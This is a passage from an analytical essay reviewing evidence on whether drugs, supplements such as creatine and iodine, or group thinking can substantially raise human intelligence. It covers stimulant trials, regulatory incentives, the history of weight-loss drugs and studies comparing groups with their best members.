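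The true averages may be smaller than the ones in the table. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that did not give usable figures, and many of those had found no effect. They also used the results for the highest dose when a study tried several, and the test closest to the drug's peak in the blood when a study tested people several times.

### Stimulants and the knapsack problem

Most laboratory tests of memory and attention are short and simple, and a drug could improve performance on them without helping anyone plan a delivery route or a budget. Bowman and colleagues therefore chose a problem that requires systematic search. A person sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable set that fits within a knapsack's weight limit. Repeatedly adding the item with the most value for its weight can fail to find the best set. Suppose the limit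 is 10 kg, and the items are one of 6 kg worth $12 and two of 5 kg worth $9 each. The 6 kg item has the most value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for another item, while the two 5 kg items fit together and are worth $18.

Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. Each time they swallowed an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor the staff knew which. These doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. After 90 minutes they attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

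People found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and made six more moves, each putting an item in or taking one out. On amphetamine they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil could have been due to chance. On methylphenidate, people spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after taking a placebo.

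The quality of this effort, measured as the value gained per move, fell on all three drugs. This measure exaggerates the problem, because people who keep moving items after finding the best answer lower their own average. But the first full knapsack, which later moves can't affect, also had fewer items in common with the best one when people were on the drugs. They seem to have started their search more haphazardly.

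Bowman and colleagues also found that people who gained more value per move than average on a placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Luck can explain why high scorers fall back towards the average, but not why they fall below it. The result still needs repeating in more than 40 people. Those who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on amphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs act in similar ways.

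### Chess and exams

Chess is closer to what people hope smart drugs will help with. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues recruited 39 male players for four days of play. Each day a player took two doses of modafinil (400 mg in total), methylphenidate (40 mg), caffeine (400 mg) or a placebo, and played twenty 15-minute games against a chess program set to match his strength. Neither the players nor the researchers knew which pill each player was taking.

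Modafinil, methylphenidate and caffeine all made the players think for longer, and the players lost more games by running out of time. No drug improved their results over all 3,059 games. When the researchers left out the 183 games that players had lost on time, 2,876 remained. In those games, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate, while the gain on caffeine was smaller and could have been due to chance.

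According to ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the journal that published the trial, the improvement was about 0.05 points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. That is one extra point in twenty games, or about the advantage of always playing White. Quartz reports the improvement as 35 points on chess's Elo rating scale, enough to move someone from about 5,000th in the world to 3,500th.

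Leaving out the games lost on time may have made the drugs look more effective than they were. Players are more likely to run out of time in difficult positions, and more games ended that way on the drugs, so the exclusion probably removed more hard games from the drug days than from the placebo days. The comparison over all games avoids this bias and shows no gain. In a passage quoted in Chess Daily News' *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs*, Franke and colleagues suggested that the drugs had not improved the quality of thinking per unit of time, but had made players more willing or able to spend time on a decision. That fits the knapsack experiment, where people on stimulants also worked for longer. The extra time may have helped in chess when the clock allowed it, but it was wasted in the knapsack problems.

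Students take these drugs mostly for exams. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students four short texts to study for 35 minutes and examined them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades out of ten were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4, differences that could easily be due to chance.

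The paper's title claims more than such a small trial can show. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. With 25 students in each group, the smallest effect the trial could detect that reliably was about 0.8, roughly four times the average effect of methylphenidate in the meta-analysis. To detect an effect of 0.2, the researchers would have needed about 400 students per group. Their result makes a large improvement unlikely but is compatible with a small one.

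### Why weaker performers often gain more

Both too little and too much dopamine in the front of the brain harm working memory. In 2007 Vijayraghavan and colleagues showed how this happens in single nerve cells of monkeys that were remembering a location. Mild stimulation of one type of dopamine receptor reduced a cell's response to the wrong locations, which made the memory clearer, but strong stimulation also reduced its response to the right one. Performance therefore follows an upside-down U as dopamine increases, like the curve Hills and Hertwig described for attention.

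The simplest curve with this shape is

*P* = *P*max − *k*(*D*\* − *D*)²

where *P* is performance, *D* is a person's dopamine level, *D*\* is the best level and *k* sets how fast performance falls away from it. A dose that raises dopamine by δ changes performance by

*k*δ[2(*D*\* − *D*) − δ]

which is positive only if the person starts more than half a dose below the best level. Let *k* = 1, the best level be 10 and the dose add 2. A person who starts at 6 gains 12 points, one at 9 gains nothing, because the dose carries them from just below the peak to just above it, and one at 10 loses 4. A trial that averaged these three people would report a small benefit.

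There is some direct evidence for this in people. The gene *COMT* makes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and one common version makes a more active enzyme, leaving less dopamine in the front of the brain. In a small 2003 study, Mattay and colleagues gave amphetamine to people with different versions. The drug made brain activity during memory tasks more efficient in people with two copies of the more active version. People with two copies of the less active version did worse on the drug when the task was hardest.

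Several reviews report that weaker performers gain more. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) reports this for both modafinil and methylphenidate, and adds that modafinil may impair creative and flexible thinking. Weaker performers may gain more because their dopamine levels are low, but there are other possible reasons. People who already get nearly every question right have little room to improve, and some people score badly at first because they are having an off day, so they would do better next time even on a placebo. The pattern also does not always appear. Sambeth and colleagues measured the working memory of most of their students beforehand, and it made no difference to the exam results.

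Past the peak of the inverted U, more of the drug makes thinking worse, so taking ten times as much cannot turn a gain of 0.2 into a gain of 2.

### Drugs for tired people

Stimulants look much stronger in people who have gone without sleep. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (2026), a meta-analysis of trials in sleep-deprived military personnel, gives an effect size of 0.54 on complex tasks such as logical reasoning, learning and memory. By contrast, Altınok's trial of ordinary young adults, *Acute Caffeine Intake Does Not Modulate Active or Reactive Inhibition* (2026), found that 250 mg of caffeine, roughly two to three cups of coffee, had no detectable effect on inhibitory control.

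Part of the contrast arises because trials in sleep-deprived people measure how much lost performance a drug restores. Suppose rested people average 100 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, and after a night without sleep they average 88. If a drug raises the sleepless average to 96, its effect size is (96 − 88) ÷ 15, or 0.53, but they still score 4 points lower than they would have after sleeping. A drug that does nothing for a rested person could have a large effect in such a trial.

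Even in trials of rested people, some of a drug's apparent benefit can come from relieving an impairment. Researchers often ask volunteers to avoid caffeine from the night before, and regular coffee drinkers can have headaches and poor concentration by morning. Caffeine then makes them feel and perform better by ending the withdrawal. In 2005 the psychologists Jack James and Peter Rogers argued that this explains most of caffeine's apparent benefits.

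### Creatine

Creatine, a cheap supplement, briefly looked like a much larger exception. In 2003 Rae and colleagues gave it to 45 young vegetarians, whose diet contains almost none, and reported gains of about one standard deviation in both working memory and abstract reasoning. On an IQ test, a gain of that size would be about 15 points.

Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, repeated the experiment with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. The team included Jan Brauner, who had defended research on smart drugs against the evolutionary argument. Each person took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order. On creatine, scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher (about 2.5 IQ points) for repeating numbers backwards and 0.09 higher (about 1 IQ point) on Raven's matrices,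 a set of pattern puzzles that correlates well with general intelligence. Neither difference was statistically significant, and vegetarians gained no more than meat-eaters.

The Raven's result comes from one of the few direct tests of whether a supplement improves reasoning. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1 IQ point to a gain of about 3, which is strong evidence against the 15-point gain that Rae and colleagues found.

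Creatine may do so little because not much of it reaches the brain. Machado (2026), in *Creatine and cognitive function*, reports that supplements typically raise brain creatine by only 3% to 10%, and some studies find no rise. In most of the studies, these increases are about as large as the measurement error of the scans. The blood-brain barrier lets little creatine through. The brain also makes its own, and may make less when more arrives from outside.

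Later evidence has not settled whether creatine has a small benefit. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, pooled 16 trials with 492 people. *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging* reports that they found a gain of 0.31 in memory but none in overall cognition. Citherlet (2026) objected in a commentary that Xu and colleagues had counted several memory tests taken by the same people as if they were separate results. The gain is therefore less certain than it appears, because several tests of one group provide less evidence than tests of separate groups.

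Creatine seems more promising when the brain is short of energy. Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance*, kept 29 people awake for 21 hours and found that cognitive performance declined less in those who had taken a single large dose. The clearest benefit is in children with rare inherited conditions that stop the body making creatine. The deficiency causes severe intellectual disability, which supplements can prevent or partly reverse by replacing the missing creatine.

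### Iodine

Iodine has raised intelligence far more than any stimulant has. The thyroid gland needs it to make hormones that guide a baby's brain development before and after birth. They help nerve cells multiply, move into place and grow the fatty sheaths that speed up their signals. If a pregnant woman gets much too little iodine, her child can be born with a severe, permanent disability. Milder shortages lower intelligence across whole districts without making anyone look ill.

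In 2005 Qian and colleagues pooled 37 Chinese studies covering about 12,000 children. Those who grew up in severely iodine-deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than children with enough iodine. The gap was about 9 points smaller where mothers had enough iodine before and during pregnancy, from supplements or other sources. Twelve points is 0.8 standard deviations, nearly four times the average effect of methylphenidate. Most of these studies compared different places or years instead of assigning iodine at random, so better schools or food may explain some of the gap.

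Evidence from the United States suggests an effect of similar size. Manufacturers there began selling iodised salt in 1924, and it spread across the country within a few years. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared Second World War enlistees born just before and just after this. The enlistment records did not include test scores, but the army sent higher scorers to the air forces, so the economists could estimate the change in IQ from recruits' assignments. They concluded that iodine had raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, and found little change where people already had plenty.

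The benefit of iodine shrinks quickly as the deficiency gets milder. In a trial that Gowachirapant and colleagues published in 2017, 832 pregnant women in India and Thailand, most only slightly deficient, took iodine or a placebo. At age five or six, the children of the two groups scored about the same. More iodine has no known benefit for the intelligence of someone who already gets enough, and a large excess can damage the thyroid.

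Iodine can raise IQ by 10 points or more in people who lack it, but this does not contradict the evolutionary argument. The genes that build the brain depend on iodine, which people got by eating seafood or living on iodine-rich soil. Supplements let the brain develop as it already does in people who get enough. Correcting other shortages, such as iron deficiency in early childhood, may also raise intelligence, but a well-fed population has already had most of these gains.

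### General intelligence and long-term use

Very few of these trials measured general intelligence. The tests that Roberts and colleagues pooled did not include reasoning puzzles such as Raven's, and success at chess depends heavily on practice. A 2020 study of up to 434,900 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, provides some indirect evidence on caffeine. According to the review *Caffeine* (2025), people who had recently consumed caffeine reacted faster but did worse on reasoning questions. This does not show that caffeine impairs reasoning, since people may consume more of it when they are tired.

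The memory and attention results still put a rough limit on any hidden gain, because a rise in *g* should also improve scores on these tests. If a test correlates 0.5 with *g*, a rise of one standard deviation in *g* should raise the score by about half a standard deviation. Methylphenidate's average effect of 0.21 would then correspond to a rise of 0.42 in *g*, or 6 IQ points, and modafinil's 0.12 to about 4. These are high estimates, because they assume that the drugs helped only by raising *g*. If that were so, scores on most kinds of test should have improved, but methylphenidate had almost no effect on switching between tasks (0.02) or updating (0.06).

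By the rule of thumb above, a trial needs only 16 people in each group to detect a much larger gain, such as 15 points, and researchers have run many trials at least that large. The no-gain premise is therefore well supported for caffeine and the common prescription stimulants, at least for a single dose, but less so for the many substances that nobody has tested in this way.

Single doses also don't show what happens to someone who takes a drug for years. Roberts and colleagues could pool only short-term results, and they used the first day of any study that ran longer. Regular use could bring larger gains than a single dose if a drug helped people learn a little more each day, or smaller gains if the brain adapted or users slept less. Children with ADHD who take methylphenidate for long periods improve much more in their symptoms than in their schoolwork, which is not encouraging. At the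 harmful extreme, *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* reports reduced cognitive function in people who regularly take high doses of methamphetamine, a close relative of amphetamine. There is very little evidence on long-term use by healthy adults at ordinary doses, and the creatine experiment, at six weeks, is long compared with most trials.

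## Whether an easy drug would have been found by now

The lack of a powerful smart drug supports the search premise only if people have looked hard enough that they would probably have found one. This requires that researchers have tested many substances in ways that would reveal a large gain, that anyone who found a good drug was free to sell it, and that people usually develop a drug soon after it becomes possible.

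### What people found without trials

There has never been a shortage of demand. Healthy people have taken substances to sharpen their minds for much of recorded history, according to Brühl, d'Angelo and Sahakian's *Neuroethical issues in cognitive enhancement* (2019), and both cocaine and amphetamine attracted early enthusiasm as aids to thinking. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, a 2021 review, includes a British survey in which 45.5% of 506 people had taken such drugs for study in the past year. In a Brazilian survey of 1,865 people, the figure was 4.2%. The British figure is probably too high, because users may be keener than others to answer such a survey. Armies are interested too, though mostly in wakefulness, and Psychiatric Times describes military research on modafinil for exhausted soldiers.

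People found caffeine and nicotine long before drug trials existed. They discovered caffeine several times, in coffee and kola in Africa, tea in Asia, and cacao and maté in the Americas. This is good evidence that no common edible plant makes people dramatically cleverer within an hour or two, because somebody would have noticed. It is only weak evidence against a drug that does not occur in nature or that takes months to work.

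Casual observation can also miss very large effects, as it did for thousands of years with iodine deficiency. People can't reliably judge a drug by how clever they feel, either. In 2013 Ilieva and colleagues gave healthy volunteers amphetamine and a placebo on different days. The volunteers thought they had done better on amphetamine, but their scores showed little sign of it.

### How many substances researchers have tested

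There seems to be no published count of the compounds that researchers have tested for cognition in healthy adults. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 review, named about two dozen specific substances in its search terms, several of them herbs. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* (2021) found 1,527 publications in the field between 1980 and 2020, but many of these are about ethics or who takes the drugs, and the trials repeatedly test the same few stimulants. *Focus on neuroenhancement* (Massa, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) started with 11,746 papers, kept 123, and called the literature meagre. Companies have tested other compounds without publishing the results, so the total number tested could be in the hundreds.

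A made-up example shows why the number matters. Suppose that a fraction *p* of compounds would give a large gain, and that a test of such a compound has a chance *q* of detecting it. The chance that *n* independent tests find nothing is

(1 − *pq*)^*n*

If one compound in 1,000 works and each test has an even chance of detecting it, *pq* is 0.0005. The chance of finding nothing is then about 90% after 200 tests and less than 1% after 10,000. The table gives this chance for other values, still with an even chance of detection.

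| Compounds that give a large gain | 25 tests | 200 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 53% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.7% |

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that one compound in 1,000 works and that none does. After 200 failures, they should still give the first possibility a little under a 50% chance. After 10,000 failures, they should give it less than 1%. A few hundred failures are therefore good evidence that powerful smart drugs are not common, but hardly any evidence against the existence of rare ones.

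An even chance of detection seems reasonable because few trials use the right dose for long enough and measure reasoning. A trial that did, with 16 people in each group, would usually detect a gain of 15 IQ points. *Nootropics as Cognitive Enhancers*, a 2022 review, reports that most of these substances do nothing after a single dose and that their long-term effects in healthy people are unknown.

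The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not. Testing ten relatives of amphetamine is closer to running one test than ten. And if every trial uses a single dose, the trials will miss any drug that takes three months to work, however many are run.

However, doctors have unintentionally tested many more compounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved roughly 2,000 active ingredients, and millions of people have taken some of them for years. Large side effects do get noticed. Upjohn learned that minoxidil grows hair when people in its blood-pressure trials became hairier (Zettler 2018, *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA*). But new hair is much easier to notice than better reasoning. If one ingredient in 1,000 gave a large gain in intelligence, and doctors or patients had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each one that did, there would be about an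 82% chance that nobody had discovered any of them. If they had a one-in-two chance of noticing, that would fall to 37%.

### What failed Alzheimer's drugs show

Companies have tried hard to find drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds in trials for it between 2002 and 2012, of which one reached the market. The others probably shouldn't be counted as failed smart drugs, because they were meant to treat a disease.

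Most failed Alzheimer's drugs should not be counted as failed attempts to make healthy people more intelligent. Alzheimer's disease kills nerve cells, and many of the drugs were meant to slow this, for example by clearing away the protein amyloid. A healthy young brain contains almost no amyloid, so a drug that removes it has no obvious way to improve such a brain, and the drug's failure in patients is no evidence about healthy people. Companies do test such drugs on healthy volunteers first, but usually on a few dozen people for a short time, to check safety.

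Drugs meant to strengthen signals between the surviving cells are more relevant. Donepezil, for example, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical involved in memory. It helps patients modestly, and in 2002 Yesavage and colleagues reported that it helped pilots remember what they had learned in a flight simulator a month earlier. But they tested only 18 pilots, nine in each group. A trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so if the true effect is smaller, a statistically significant result probably exaggerates it. Later trials in healthy people gave mixed results. If simply increasing a memory-related signal could make people much cleverer, we would expect to have seen it with these drugs, although patients with damaged brains may respond less than healthy people would.

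### Rules and incentives

The FDA has approved several drugs that treat no disease, although regulators are often said to approve drugs only for diseases. Nova Policy Network's *Reassessing FDA Pathways for Nootropics and Cognitive Enhancers* describes the American system as tied to therapeutic intent, with no validated way to weigh the risks and benefits of enhancement. Zettler shows that the law is broader, defining a drug as a product intended to treat disease or to affect "the structure or any function of the body". In 1988 the FDA approved minoxidil for baldness in men, after trials in which 26% of men on the drug reported moderate to dense regrowth, against 11% on a placebo. In 2002 it approved Botox for frown lines, despite warnings about rare but serious harm.

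A company could apply to the FDA to sell a drug for raising intelligence. It would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is harder when the people taking the drug are healthy. It would also have to persuade the agency that the benefit it measured matters outside the laboratory. The closest claim companies can make now is that caffeine tablets restore alertness in tired people.

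One company came close to testing the rules. Cephalon (2009) gave armodafinil, a close relative of modafinil sold as Nuvigil, to 427 healthy adults flying from the United States to Europe, and applied to market it for "jet lag disorder". The neuroscientist Anjan Chatterjee told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Brave Neuro World* that the FDA was in a quandary because approval might open the door to cognitive enhancement generally. The agency rejected the application twice in 2010, and the company gave up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cephalon drops attempt to get jet-lag drug OK’d* (2010), the FDA's stated concern both times was the patient-reported data. However, the agency had accepted people's own ratings of their hair and wrinkles. The rejections may reflect weaker evidence rather than a higher standard for enhancement, but they are unlikely to have encouraged other companies.

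Existing sales further reduce drug makers' incentive to run trials. American doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, though its maker can promote it only for approved ones. The FDA has never evaluated Adderall, Ritalin or Provigil (modafinil) as study aids. Their makers already profit from students' use, and a proper trial might show that the drugs barely work for studying.

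Supplement makers have even less reason to run trials. *The False Promise of Smart Pills in a Loosely Regulated Market* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2024) explains that they do not have to give the FDA evidence of safety before or after they start selling. They may also claim effects on the body's normal functions, as long as they do not claim to treat a disease. A company that paid for a good trial of a common herb would also help every competitor that sells it. So companies are quite free to sell smart pills, and they sell many, but this produces little knowledge of what works.

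The rules have loosened somewhat for people who are ill. The National Academies' *Enabling Discovery, Development, and Translation of Treatments for Cognitive Dysfunction in Depression* (2015) summarises a workshop at which an FDA official said the agency had begun to accept poor thinking as a treatment target in depression, separate from low mood. In 2018 the FDA let the label of the antidepressant vortioxetine include results on mental speed. Neither step helps a company that wants to sell to healthy people.

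These obstacles affect whether a company looks for an intelligence drug, but they would not keep one off the market if the company already knew that it added 15 IQ points. The hair-loss drug minoxidil earned an estimated $1.2 billion worldwide in 2015, and a pill for intelligence would surely earn more. A company that has not yet found such a drug can test a compound on patients or on healthy people. Only testing on patients offers an established route to approval and insurers who may pay for the drug.

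### Smart drugs that did not arrive

Some well-funded people did look for a drug that raises intelligence, and they expected quick results. The Romanian chemist Corneliu Giurgea, who coined the word "nootropic", said in the 1970s that humanity would not wait millions of years for evolution to produce a better brain. In the October 2005 Scientific American article *Smarter on Drugs*, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga wrote that many smart drugs were in clinical trials and could be on sale within five years.

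He had in mind drugs such as MEM 1414, which was supposed to be available some time after 2008. It came from Memory Pharmaceuticals, a company that the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel had helped found to develop drugs that raise the activity of CREB, a protein that helps to form long-term memories. At least a dozen other drugs, inspired by the fast-learning "Doogie" mice, were heading for trials. None of these drugs became a memory pill for healthy people. The drug company Roche bought Memory Pharmaceuticals in 2008, and MEM 1414 never reached the market.

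Gazzaniga himself wrote that many drugs that improved memory in laboratory animals had "failed miserably" in people, and he wondered whether evolution had already set the brain's chemistry at the best levels.

These failures are stronger evidence than the same number of random tests would be, because the researchers were working on known mechanisms of learning. But there were only twelve, and if each drug had a one-in-ten chance of success, all twelve would fail 28% of the time. The forecasts were also mostly about memory, so even a success might have done little for general intelligence. Still, the failures count strongly against the idea that a powerful drug was within easy reach as soon as scientists understood some of the chemistry of learning.

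### The long search for a weight-loss drug

Weight loss is a useful test of the premise that an easy drug would have been found by now, because demand was enormous and success came late. Almost 900 million adults have obesity (Lasker Foundation, 2024). The search for a drug began with thyroid extract in the late nineteenth century, according to *Signaling pathways in obesity*. In the 1930s people took dinitrophenol, which makes cells burn fuel as heat, and some died from it. Later "rainbow pills" combined amphetamine, thyroid hormone and other drugs, and a US Senate investigation linked them to more than 60 deaths. *Semaglutide for weight loss* (Tzoulis and Baldeweg, 2024) reports that more than 20 weight-loss drugs have been withdrawn for safety reasons.

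The drugs that stayed on sale were weak. In *Anti-obesity drug discovery*, Müller, Blüher and colleagues (2021) report that before semaglutide the average approved drug reduced weight by only 3% to 7% more than a placebo. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2021) gave 1,961 adults semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with help with diet and exercise. Half of those on semaglutide lost at least 15% of their weight, compared with 5% of those on the placebo. Jastreboff, Aronne and colleagues (2022) reported even larger losses among 2,539 adults over 72 weeks in *Tirzepatide Once Weekly for the Treatment of Obesity*. The table compares these results with trials of earlier drugs that Müller and colleagues collected. The trials differed in length and in the people they recruited, so small differences between drugs mean little.

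| Drug | On sale in the US for weight loss | Average change on drug | Average change on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenfluramine | 1973–1997 | −5.4% | −2.8% |
| Sibutramine | 1997–2010 | −1.7% | +0.7% |
| Orlistat | from 1999 | −10.2% | −6.1% |
| Liraglutide | from 2014 | −8.0% | −2.6% |
| Semaglutide | from 2021 | −14.9% | −2.4% |
| Tirzepatide (highest dose) | from 2023 | −20.9% | −3.1% |

The weight loss achieved with drugs has continued to grow. In May 2026, Eli Lilly's *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, delivered powerful weight loss* (2026) reported that people who stayed on the highest dose of the experimental drug lost an average of 28.3% of their body weight over 80 weeks, against 2.2% on a placebo.

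These newer drugs all imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It helps the body release insulin and makes people feel full. Scientists identified its active form in the 1980s and knew by the 1990s that it made animals eat less, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Ripples of Discovery Created a New Wave of Weight-loss Medications*. But the natural hormone has to be injected and lasts only a couple of minutes in the blood. In the early 1990s Pfizer paid for work on it as a diabetes treatment. Jeffrey Flier, one of the researchers, recalls in *Pfizer ended up passing on my GLP-1 work* (2024) that Pfizer gave the team a year to find a way to deliver it without a needle. They failed, and Pfizer later ended the agreement.

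Chemists then spent decades making the molecule last longer. Exenatide, based on a substance in lizard venom, went on sale for diabetes in 2005 and needed two injections a day. Liraglutide followed in 2010 with one a day, and semaglutide in 2017 with one a week. According to the University of Queensland's *The rise of Ozempic*, the later drugs also reached the brain's GLP-1 receptors better, which increased weight loss. Few people expected this. *Obesity Drug Update*, a 2010 review subtitled "The Lost Decade?", described the GLP-1 drugs as primarily for diabetes and suggested that doctors might not prescribe them for obesity as such.

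A run of weak drugs is poor evidence about the best possible drug when the next one works in a different way. In 2010, someone could have applied the search premise to weight loss, citing a century of demand and a long list of failures. They would have been right that no easy drug remained, if "easy" means quick to find. But they would have been wrong to conclude that a drug with a large effect was unlikely to arrive soon, because one arrived within eleven years.

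Intelligence may still be a much harder target than weight. Storing fat protected people from famine, so evolution favored strong appetites. These no longer suit people with plenty of food, and a drug can weaken them. The body also has a hormone that reduces appetite, and some weight-loss drugs prolong its signal. Nobody has found a comparable hormone that raises general intelligence.

Researchers also had better guidance in searching for weight-loss drugs than for drugs that raise intelligence. Stomach surgery had already shown that large, lasting weight loss was possible in adults, whereas no operation makes a healthy adult much cleverer. Weight is easy to measure, and Müller and colleagues found that drugs that made rodents lose weight generally did the same in people, though with an effect two to four times smaller. Mice cannot take a test of abstract reasoning, and drugs that improved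 their memory have mostly disappointed in people. Timmerman Report's *The Tao of Drucker* contrasts the decades of careful physiology behind the GLP-1 drugs with the "happy accidents" that produced many drugs for the brain. A field that depends on accidents needs to test a great many compounds, and nobody has done that for intelligence in healthy people.

GLP-1 drugs were also easier to fund than a drug for intelligence would be. The early ones brought in revenue as diabetes treatments while chemists improved them. A drug for intelligence would probably need a similar first market among patients. The largest such market is people with Alzheimer's disease, which destroys the cells the drug would have to act on.

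## What people gain by thinking in groups or linking their brains

The no-gain premise covers networks as well as drugs. People can combine their minds through language, as juries and research teams do, or through devices that carry signals from one brain to another. People have formed groups for as long as they have been able to talk, so there is plenty of evidence about what groups can do, but linked brains have existed for little more than a decade, in a few laboratories.

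### Why several people can do better than one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a vote is more reliable than the people who cast it. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

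where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The same arithmetic works against voters who are worse than a coin toss. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

These gains depend on the voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose the voters all rely on the same evidence. On 70% of questions, that evidence favors the right answer, and each voter has a 75% chance of being right. On the other 30%, it misleads them, and each has a 25% chance. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of 101 is nearly always right on the first kind of question and nearly always wrong on the second, so it is right about 70% of the time, and adding a million voters would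 not improve this.

Averaging people's guesses has a similar limit. If the errors in *n* guesses have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent guesses. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth fewer than five independent ones, and no crowd of any size is worth more than five.

Voting and averaging only combine answers that people already have. A group can find new answers if its members search separately and can recognise a good idea when somebody else has it. If each person has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one person solves it is 64% in a group of 50 and 98% in a group of 200. But if the puzzle is beyond everyone in the group, the chance is zero whatever the group's size.

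### Why numbers stop helping

Two people need one line of communication, but *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Suppose everyone in an office works 40 hours a week and spends a quarter of an hour of it with each colleague. In an office of ten, this takes each person a little over two hours. In an office of 100 it takes almost 25. The hours left for other work, added up over the whole office, are

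*n* × (40 − 0.25(*n* − 1))

which comes to 1,210 for 40 people, peaks at 1,620 for about 80, and falls to 1,525 for 100. Doubling the staff from 40 to 80 adds only a third to the work done, and hiring another 20 after that reduces it.

Real organisations avoid most of this because not everybody talks to everybody. If each of 100 people except the head reports to one manager, there are only 99 lines of communication. But news then has to pass through several people to cross the organisation, and each of them shortens it and may leave out something important.

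Conversation is also slow because only one person can usefully speak at a time. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone.

### Groups compared with their best member

Saying that a group is "smarter" than an individual can mean that it beats its average member or that it beats its best one. Beating the average member is a low standard. On a normal curve, the best of six random people is about 1.27 standard deviations above average, or 19 IQ points. A group of six that always found its best member and followed that person's answer would therefore look 19 points smarter than a typical member, though nobody had thought of anything new. Even in a group of a million, this method would gain only about 4.9 standard deviations, well short of the seven that *Overview of strong human intelligence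 amplification methods* sets as its target.

In *The Task Space*, the broadest test so far, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) gave 20 tasks to 1,231 people who worked alone, in threes or in sixes. Each task had three levels of difficulty, making 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size. To see what the groups gained from talking, the researchers compared them with random sets of three or six people who had worked alone. The groups beat a random member of such a set in 93% of the combinations, but beat the best member in only 26%. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best member's to 60% better.

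Groups did best on tasks like unscrambling words, where members could check an answer once somebody had found it, and worst on tasks like moral dilemmas, where nobody could prove who was right. This fits the idea that a group gains mainly by searching widely and then recognising the answer.

Groups' advantage over individuals grows with complexity on some tasks but not on others. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had people assign students to rooms under various constraints. When the problem was complex, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than any individual. *The Task Space* confirms that groups' lead over the average individual grew with complexity in the room problem, but finds that it shrank as a Whac-a-Mole game became more complex.

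Pairs show a similar pattern on a test that comes close to measuring general intelligence. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) had 105 pairs of students do half of the Raven's matrices alone and the other half together. They got 69% right alone and 80% right together. The better member of a random pair would be expected to score about 80% alone, so the pairs seem to have done about as well as if that person had answered for both.

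The same students improved more on trick questions, from 48% correct alone to 70% in pairs. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but once a partner suggests 5 cents, they can easily check that it is right. Some of this gain probably came from having a second try, because the pairs answered the same questions the students had just answered alone.

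A group can still be the sensible choice when it does worse than its best member, since people often don't know in advance who that is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports the same weakness in teams of AI agents, which match their average member but not their best. The experiments with people suggest that a small group talking for an hour or two usually does as well as a good individual, and only sometimes does better.

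### The dispute over a collective intelligence factor

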